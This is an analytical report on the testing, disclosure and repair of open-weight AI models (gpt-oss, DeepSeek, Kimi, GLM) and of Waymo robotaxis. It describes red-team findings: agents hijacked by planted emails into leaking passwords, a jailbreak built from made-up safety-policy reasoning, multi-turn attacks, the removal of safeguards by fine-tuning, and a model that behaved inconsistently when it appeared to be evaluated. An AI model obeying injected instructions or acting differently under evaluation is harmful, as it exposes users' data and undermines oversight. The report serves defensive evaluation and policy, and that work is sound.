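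The company also compared gpt-oss with existing open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, and found that it added little to what they could already do in biology. Anthropic defended Fable 5 with the same reasoning. Wallace and colleagues recognise that, under this reasoning, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking decisive. They add that more training data or better tools might have strengthened their attack. As with the attacks on KataGo, their result shows the least an attacker could achieve, though OpenAI's resources make the test more informative than most.

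Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They did not repeat the experiments. Few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure to do so, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The reviewers received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, and had an hour to question the researchers.

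According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. As a result, OpenAI gave the model extra training on laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors, which made the simulated attack stronger where the model had been weakest.

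METR also asked what results would put a model in the High category. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them. Reviewers can improve a test without knowing its threshold, but they cannot tell whether the model passed. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review, and removed a reference to the draft paper at OpenAI's request. METR disclosed this and said its conclusions had not changed.

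### The $500,000 contest

On the day of the release, OpenAI opened a public contest to find new weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b. Teams of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry, according to Turkmenportal, and judges from OpenAI and other laboratories would choose ten winners to receive $50,000 each. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), published by the German research centre MCML, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries. MCML's team placed in the top 20 with a study of weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model's reasoning.

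*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant who blogs as ndurner, singles out a project that added made-up reasoning about safety policy to a user's prompt. This got the model to disregard the rule that its operator's instructions outrank a user's. OpenAI already knew that gpt-oss was weak in this area. The table shows how often the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, passed some of the model card's tests.

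| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withstanding known jailbreaks (non-violent crime) | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Keeping the operator's instructions secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Resisting users who try to override those instructions | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

The high scores in the first row are for known jailbreaks, so they could not predict how the models would do against thousands of people paid to invent new ones.

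*Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by ndurner, describes another entry, which earned an honourable mention for showing that the model behaved inconsistently when it appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. If that is right, deployers should be wary of relying on test scores. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, concluded from its entry that companies need to test whole systems of AI agents as well as the models inside them. It sells a product for such testing, but the misconfigured filter at DEF CON supports its conclusion.

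OpenAI does not appear to have published corrected weights, or a list of the findings and what it did about each. In April 2026 its page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, still offered the two original models. It also offered a newer pair, gpt-oss-safeguard, which deployers can use to classify content, for example as a filter around their own copy of gpt-oss. OpenAI reports that the new pair scored 46.3 and 43.6 per cent accuracy in a test of applying several content policies, compared with about 32 per cent for the originals.

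### Why the order of testing matters

*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes the contest as part of a change in how the field tests models alongside rapid product releases. Public testing after release is tolerable for a served model, because the developer can still fix the flaws people find. With gpt-oss, the few reviewers who saw the work early could have influenced the decision to release the model, but the thousands who came later could only help improve the next one or warn people using this one.

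OpenAI could have run the contest first, with the model on its own servers, and trained gpt-oss against the best entries before publishing the weights. The prompt with the made-up reasoning, for example, did not require a copy of the model. This would have delayed the release by at least a few weeks, and new variants of the attacks would probably have appeared anyway, as they did with KataGo, but every downloaded copy would have started with better defences. Attacks that change the weights are harder to test this way, because outsiders would need either the weights or a secure way to fine-tune the model on OpenAI's machines.

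Testing after release would still be necessary, since people keep inventing attacks and building new products. Publishing the results is easier to justify for an open model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in the same month as the contest, put all findings under an NDA. OpenAI could not have repaired everyone's copy of gpt-oss, however long it kept the findings secret. A published jailbreak is of limited use to someone who runs their own copy, since they can train away its refusals. It is more useful against a company's chatbot built on gpt-oss, where the attacker controls only the prompt. A short embargo would let such companies add a filter before the method became public.

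### When a warning is enough

The gpt-oss model card warned deployers that instructions from the operator might be less effective at preventing jailbreaks than they were with o4-mini, and suggested fine-tuning the models to resist any jailbreaks that deployers encountered. A small charity without its own engineers probably couldn't follow that advice, but it could decide not to give the model access to its clients' records.

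Documentation is thus an adequate remedy when the person who reads it can prevent the harm and wants to. A careful software company can act on the warning about legal advice, but the warning does not protect a client whose lawyer trusts an invented case. The warning must also reach people who downloaded the model earlier. Neither the Allen Institute nor OpenAI can count on that, because people who already have the files have no particular reason to look at the model card again.

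A warning does not prevent deliberate misuse. The DEF CON participants found jailbreaks that the Allen Institute's safety work had missed, and McGregor and colleagues expect the participants' reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard. But someone who wants harmful answers can keep the old version, and a model card that describes its weaknesses may help them choose it.

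## DeepSeek and Kimi: a government publishes weaknesses in models no one can withdraw

OpenAI and the Allen Institute decided who would test their open models, and when. But a government can test an open model without the developer's permission, because anyone can download the weights. Since September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department office that later examined Fable 5's safeguards, has published evaluations of several Chinese models, including models from DeepSeek and from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi series. Some of the weaknesses it found were serious, but neither CAISI nor the developers could withdraw the copies people already had.

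### Hijacked agents and jailbroken models

The evaluation of 30 September 2025 covered three DeepSeek models: R1, its revision R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Most measured ability, but some tested for weaknesses.

One weakness was agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at an AI agent. An agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for instance by reading a mailbox or running a program. CAISI had earlier practised testing for hijacking with AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a chat system and a bank. A tester might plant an email telling the agent to forward the user's password, then ask the agent to summarise the day's messages. The attack succeeds if the agent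 forwards the password.

Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. The ratio does not show how often the attacks worked, but *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives one absolute figure: R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for the American models.

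CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of them, and the American models to 8 per cent. The announcement gave these rates without describing the technique, so companies could learn of the weakness without attackers learning much.

CAISI's announcement does not mention giving DeepSeek advance notice. Notice would have let DeepSeek start on a better version and let hosts add filters, but a long embargo would mainly have kept deployers uninformed, as an earlier delay already had. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

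### The later evaluations

CAISI's next reports on the two developers focused on their models' capabilities. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and political censorship, but not for vulnerability to hijacking or jailbreaking. Its main evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro did not test for these weaknesses either (CAISI, 2026).

| Published | Chinese models | American models compared | Tests for weaknesses | Main result |
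|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Hijacking and jailbreaking | Far weaker than the American models on both |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | None | Modestly more capable than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | None | About eight months behind the best American models |
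| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 alongside | GPT-5.5 and several versions of Opus | Hijacking and jailbreaking | GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The leading American models for hacking | Whether safeguards stopped hacking tasks | They did not |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the later security tests. It compares GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI planted 31 publicly available hijacking attacks in simulated emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, it picked the attack that worked best in practice runs, then tested that attack on new scenarios. In a second test, an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model.

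Choosing attacks separately for each model makes the test harder to pass by accident. KataGo's retrained networks looked safe until someone trained an attacker specifically against them. The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, and it resisted the tailored ones longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American models.

Its safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building exploits but did not sound malicious.

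The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed the whole attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and was built with a path for the attacker. The two institutes did not test whether K3 itself was easy to hijack.

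They published on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot put K3 online and four days before the deadline it had set for releasing the weights. Moonshot could still have delayed the release or tried to strengthen the safeguards. According to TechInformed, it later released the weights under a custom licence. It also released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, and CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of that model.

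### Whether the comparisons were fair

In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI reached the American closed models through online services, with their developers' filters switched on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, so it was comparing finished products with bare models. DeepSeek's own website might block requests that a downloaded copy answers, and CAISI acknowledges that testing hosted versions could give different results, especially on security.

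CAISI tests this way because a company running a Chinese model itself would get the model without those filters. The results are relevant to that company, at least until it adds its own filter, but less useful to one that buys access from a host with good filters. Someone deciding which model to download would also want to know how DeepSeek compared with gpt-oss alone, which the headline averages for American models do not show.

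The evaluation also had a clear political purpose. CAISI was acting on President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the result as "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking tests support a narrower conclusion, that three particular models were unsafe choices for an agent with access to email or passwords, as an American model with the same failure rate would be.

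CAISI has since published results that fit Lutnick's message less well. In 2025 it had found an American model that cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It says it chose its benchmarks before seeing V4's results, which addresses the suspicion, at least for that report, that it picks unflattering tests. Politics can still influence which models CAISI tests and when it publishes, as the delay over R1 suggests.

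Outsiders can check much of this work because they can download the same models, although CAISI keeps some of its tests private. In November 2025, the American networking company Cisco published its own study of eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b, from American, Chinese and European developers. Cisco compared single-turn attacks, which use one prompt, with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker keeps talking after a refusal, rewords the request or approaches it gradually.

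The multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn attacks. Their success rate ranged from about 26 per cent against Google's Gemma 3 to about 93 per cent against Mistral Large 2, a French model, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models. The difference between multi-turn and single-turn results suggests that single-turn tests, such as CAISI's 30 hacking requests, may make a model look safer than it is in a long conversation. Cisco sells products that test and filter AI models, so it benefits if companies decide that open models need extra protection.

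### Why a repair does not reach the copies

When DeepSeek publishes a safer model, the old files keep working, and a company that has built its software around V3.1 may go on using them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the loss of control over released files as permanent, because people can redistribute them and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

A newer version may not fix the weakness. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek V3.2 also worked, unchanged, on V4 Pro.

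Users of a derived model depend on the company that adapted it to repair weaknesses inherited from the original. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes how the coding company Cursor trained the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further and offered the result under its own name, as Composer 2. If someone finds a weakness in K2.5, Moonshot can correct it in the next Kimi, but that will not change Composer 2. Cursor would have to check whether its own training had removed the weakness and, if not, either repair Composer 2 or repeat that training on a newer Kimi.

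Cursor knows which model it started from, but other businesses may not. In their report on Chinese models, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that companies can adapt a model, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. A business using one of these products would not know that a warning about Kimi applied to its own software. Even a business that knew the origin would need to test its own version, because further training might have weakened the fault or made it worse.

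Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that did work. A model's refusals are learned behaviour and depend on the same weights as everything else it has learned. The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The problem does not depend on that estimate being exact, since OpenAI's own researchers brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero. Because safeguards can be removed, CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

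Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that training a model further on harmless examples can make it more willing to answer dangerous requests. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its appointment letters could therefore weaken the model's refusals, and would notice only if it tested them again.

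### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Before release, a developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training makes a model less likely to use dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker gains little by removing the refusals without also teaching it the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, much smaller than Kimi K3. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with other kinds of built-in protection, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool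 might look up what its developer had removed.

Hacking is harder to filter because it relies on general programming skill. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which the company says lowered the model's cybersecurity score by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal benchmark, up from its predecessor's 33. According to Moonshot, the score rose because better programming data had improved the model's hacking along with everything else.

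These figures come from Moonshot itself. The company had designed K3.1 Pro to find and patch holes in code, so it wanted the model to have much of the ability that the filter worked against. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model and noted that the model refused no questions on safety grounds. Filtering probably works best for specialised facts that are of little use in a model's other tasks.

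Filtering dangerous facts out of training data does little to prevent hijacking, which doesn't depend on such facts. An agent obeys a planted email because its developer trained it to follow instructions in text. Filtering also happens before training, so it cannot help anyone already running an older model.

### After the findings

Use of Chinese models was growing fast before CAISI's first report, with downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites up nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the months after the report, so its effect on downloads is unknown, but demand continued. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60 per cent of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. The figure excludes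 companies that run models on their own machines.

On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. The Commerce Department, the Navy and some states had already restricted it. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) states that contractors who find such a product in their government work must report it within three business days.

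The order responded to more than CAISI's results. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* lists the reasons for the order: DeepSeek stores users' data in China and sends prompts to Chinese servers, its products have security flaws, and their answers may be inaccurate, biased or harmful. The concerns about data apply mainly to DeepSeek's own app and online service. An agency running V3.1 on an American server would not send its prompts to DeepSeek, but the order covers that use too. The order does not cover Kimi, which would be just as dangerous in an agent if it had the same weakness.

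DHS also did not make the order public until 19 October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) says that agencies had 60 days from the date of issue to request an exception, so that period had ended before the order became public. Agencies presumably heard about the order sooner, but a contractor that relied on the public notice learned of it nearly three months after it was issued.

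In November the House committees recommended going further. Their proposals, listed in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, would bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks "handwavy". They warn that ordinary evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models, but he thinks this is probably true of any AI system. He is more impressed by the precautions at DoorDash, a food-delivery company that uses some of these models. It treats their outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model files, and relies on several overlapping safeguards.

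Hosts and developers changed less. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had tested R1 before offering it to customers. According to Just Security, Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to assess the risks. DeepSeek does not appear to have published a fix for the hijacking weaknesses, although one of its researchers said at a conference in November that the company was considering limiting some of its models' abilities. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It had other reasons too, since it now belongs to SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models.

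### The case for open weights

CAISI's own work is a good argument for open weights. Outside testing matters especially for Chinese developers, because many withhold the details of their internal safety tests, according to Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

Outside inspection can also correct an alarming first impression. In autumn 2026 the research company Cohere Labs found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models, running on a tester's own machine, very occasionally tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server. This looked like a possible backdoor, a hidden function planted by the developer. Other security companies reproduced the behaviour and looked for a trigger, which a deliberate backdoor would probably need. They could not rule out a backdoor, but each thought a training accident was more likely. With a closed model, outsiders would have had to rely heavily on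 the developer's explanation.

People who hold a model's weights can add safeguards as well as remove them. A bank that discovers its agent obeys instructions hidden in invoices can train the model to resist them, and test the result before relying on it. It does not have to persuade the developer that the problem is serious, as Barton-Cooper tried to do with xAI. A customer of a closed model can add filters and limit what the agent may do, but can retrain it only if the developer offers that service, and on the developer's terms.

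Independence from a single supplier may be the most practical benefit. Businesses that used Fable 5 lost it within hours of Lutnick's letter, but no developer or government can switch off a model that runs on a company's own machines. The company can also keep its data there. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through online access, and a company with the weights can change hosts if its current one raises prices. In a July 2026 press release from the House Committee on Homeland Security, even the chairmen investigating Chinese models acknowledged the attraction of lower costs, customisation and less dependence on a few proprietary suppliers. They want the United States to support its own open-weight models.

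This independence has limits. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. A small business without suitable computers will also depend on whoever hosts the model for it.

Defenders also gain from cheap, capable models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the vulnerabilities that a security company had planted in test applications, at a cost of 81 cents each. The closed models in the test, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, found no more and cost at least $9.54 each time they found one. The company was testing its own product, and the prices left out part of the cost of a full scan. Still, a town council or a small software firm might be able to afford such a check only with an open model.

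Attackers benefit in the same way, so the case weakens as models become better at hacking. UK AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, because they can use the best closed systems to find and repair vulnerabilities before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives estimates that open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones in September 2026 and may have fallen as much as nine months behind since then. However, five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three percentage points of it on an important cybersecurity benchmark.

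## Robotaxis: a legal duty to report defects and update the fleet

The robotaxi company Waymo owns every car in its fleet and can change the software in thousands of them within two weeks, whereas nobody can update every downloaded copy of DeepSeek or Kimi. American law treats Waymo much like any other carmaker, so it must report any safety defect in its cars to the government and repair it.

### Better than the average driver

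Robotaxis are superhuman only in a statistical sense. KataGo beats professional Go players, but studies of Waymo compare its crash rate with that of human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers the 56.7 million miles Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from a federal database and its mileage from the company, then compared its crash rates with police-reported rates for similar human-driven vehicles on similar roads in the same places. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). Its injury rates were also significantly lower for crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and for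 single-vehicle crashes. Waymo's rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types.

A newer study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, extends the data to 127 million miles, up to September 2025. It tests whether Waymo looks safe only because of when its cars are on the road. Human drivers crash at two to six times their average rate between midnight and 4 a.m. Waymo had fewer injury crashes and airbag deployments than human drivers in every period. Waymo's two new studies of time and location have passed peer review, according to a Waymo post reprinted by Awan (2026) in *Waymo research*.

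The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large difference. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes serious enough that the police would probably have recorded them. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautions that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the gap. The overall rate is based on only 64 Waymo crashes.

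Waymo now claims 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles, up to June 2026. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The studies also do not test how the cars respond to people trying to make them fail, and crash statistics do not include cases where a car breaks the law without hitting anything.

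### Stopping a car with a traffic cone

In July 2023, a group of anonymous anti-car activists called Safe Street Rebel found that they could disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The exploit needed no computer and worked on cars from both Waymo and Cruise. Mission Local watched the activists stop a car from each company in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. The companies could send people to rescue a car in as little as ten minutes.

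The activists wanted publicity before the California Public Utilities Commission decided whether both companies could offer paid rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. One organiser told reporters that a cone disabling a car with billions of dollars of investment behind it was "a funny image", according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. The group asked to remain anonymous because it was unclear whether the protest was legal.

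KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that Waymo called the protest "vandalism". Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the protest had little effect on its fleet. The commission approved the expansion that August.

Stopping is usually safest when a car has something unexpected on its bonnet. If Waymo had trained its cars to ignore cones there, they might also have ignored an object they should have stopped for. But a stationary car can block a bus or a fire engine, and anyone who had seen the videos could repeat the trick. Sending someone to remove the cone was a tolerable response to a few protesters, but it would not have worked against a campaign that stopped hundreds of cars at once.

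### How a recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the federal law on vehicle defects. That law covers a vehicle's performance as well as its parts, so faulty driving software can be a defect if it creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A recall normally has five steps.

1. Investigation. The manufacturer looks into crashes, complaints and its own monitoring data. NHTSA can open its own investigation and require the company to hand over documents and answer questions.
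2. Decision. The manufacturer decides whether the problem is a safety defect. If it refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall after giving it a chance to respond, and the two may end up in court.
3. Report. Within five working days of deciding that a defect exists, the manufacturer must tell NHTSA which vehicles are affected, what is wrong and how it discovered the problem. NHTSA publishes the report.
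4. Remedy. The manufacturer must fix the problem at no charge to the owner. Installing new software counts as a repair, so the cars need not return to a garage.
5. Notice and follow-up. The manufacturer notifies owners and dealers. If the repair seems inadequate, NHTSA can open a "recall query" and eventually order further action.

Most recalls are called voluntary because the manufacturer decides on them before NHTSA issues an order. But once the manufacturer has decided that there is a defect, the law requires the company to report and repair it.

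A manufacturer does not have to wait for a complete repair before reporting a defect. Waymo had installed only an interim remedy when it disclosed, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Coordinated disclosure of a software vulnerability would usually allow the company to keep the flaw secret while it finished the repair. Secrecy would do little to reduce the danger from a flooded road, because the danger exists whether or not anyone knows about the defect.

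### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove past it.

Waymo had introduced the fault with an update, according to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were already designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as being in the way and move off to clear the road. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, which shows that central updating can spread a new weakness as efficiently as a repair.

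The first failure Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus. An incident in Atlanta that day, probably the same one, made the news and led NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month after noticing that more of their cars were passing school buses. On 30 October the company decided to issue a repair outside its normal release schedule, and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo attributes 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

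The school district in Austin, Texas, which had video from cameras on its buses, told NHTSA about 19 violations. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had reassured the district about its software updates. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have received the update, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials also pointed to at least three incidents after the update was complete. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

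In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent from NHTSA's defects office on 24 November, Tanya Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned "to file a recall for the fix". Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, 15 days after the last car had been updated. By Waymo's account, the reporting deadline therefore ran from December, although its engineers had identified the behaviour in October.

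The recall put Waymo's repair on the public record, along with the cause of the defect, the dates and the number of cars. It also gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check, though it didn't require Waymo to install anything more. Waymo owned every car, so it had no other owners to notify. The rules on notifying owners and dealers do nothing for schoolchildren, who were the people most at risk.

Waymo's chief safety officer defended the company's record when he announced the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes his claim that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This may well be true, but a recall depends on whether a particular defect creates an unreasonable risk, and a good average safety record does not remove that risk.

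### After the repair

The violations continued into 2026. By late January, Austin had counted 23 and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Austin was still asking Waymo to stop driving at school times. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, opened its own inquiry.

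One of the later failures had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted the assistant, in Michigan, to say whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Correcting how the software predicted the movements of buses would not have been enough to prevent the Waymo car's failure. Waymo also needed to train its assistants better, or keep the car stopped while its cameras detected an extended arm.

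In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the repair. NHTSA has not yet established why. The original fault may have remained in some situations, or the later incidents may have had separate causes, like the incident on 12 January.

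Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation. As with KataGo's repairs, a better test would include buses, streets and signals that differ from those in the reported failures.

The Austin case also shows that regulators can learn a lot from people outside the company. Waymo had data from every car, but cameras on the district's buses provided an independent count of failures, including some after the repair. The district didn't need access to Waymo's software to collect this evidence.

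### Stickers on road signs

The school-bus fault appeared in ordinary traffic, but researchers have also shown that an attacker can make cars miss a road sign by putting specially designed stickers on it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of such attacks on four popular car models. These cars had driver assistance but were not robotaxis, and the researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver.

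They did not have access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to fool two publicly available image-recognition models, hoping that the same patterns would fool the cars. They reproduced three attacks from earlier research and tested them on STOP signs and 25 mph signs, on an empty rooftop car park at 5 mph. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, three times each.

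Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of STOP signs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred to other models. One of the two successful attacks had worked less than 20 per cent of the time in its original tests, so this car was easier to fool than the academic models. An average across several products would hide that weakness from drivers of the vulnerable car.

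The researchers think the success rate is low partly because many cars remember signs. Three of the four models kept a sign in memory until they had passed its location, even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore fool it at every moment when it could recognise the sign. If there are five such moments and the attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of working at each, it succeeds at all five about 3 per cent of the time.

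Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker puts up a fake sign, because the car needs to be fooled only once. With the same numbers, the fake sign succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. It could make a car brake suddenly where nobody expects it to. The researchers did not try fake signs on the four cars, but in their tests on image-recognition models, fake signs were two to five times as successful as hiding attacks after accounting for memory.

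Memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. The one model that did not keep signs in memory resisted every attack, while the vulnerable model did keep them. The researchers could not determine the other reasons without inspecting the manufacturers' software.

Wang, Xie and colleagues told the manufacturers of all four models about the results. Under their agreement with the companies, they did not identify the cars. They published a list of five models, four of which they had tested, without saying which one was vulnerable. This made the attack harder to use, but a recall would have told the vulnerable car's owners to watch for STOP signs themselves, and they could not learn that from the paper.

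### Defects that need an attacker

Recalls work because the government can identify the manufacturer, the manufacturer can find the vehicles, and the vehicles can be repaired. All of this is unusually easy with robotaxis. Waymo knew which software each car was running and could change it without an owner's permission. A company that sells cars to the public has to find the owners through registration records and, if their cars cannot receive updates over the air, persuade them to visit a dealer.

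It is less clear whether a company must recall a car because of a weakness that only a deliberate attacker can trigger. The law defines safety as protection against unreasonable risks from a vehicle's design or performance, and does not exclude risks that involve a criminal. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although nobody was known to have used the method to hurt anyone. But in 2023, when state attorneys general called for a recall of Kia and Hyundai cars that were easy to steal, NHTSA declined to require one, citing the role of criminals.

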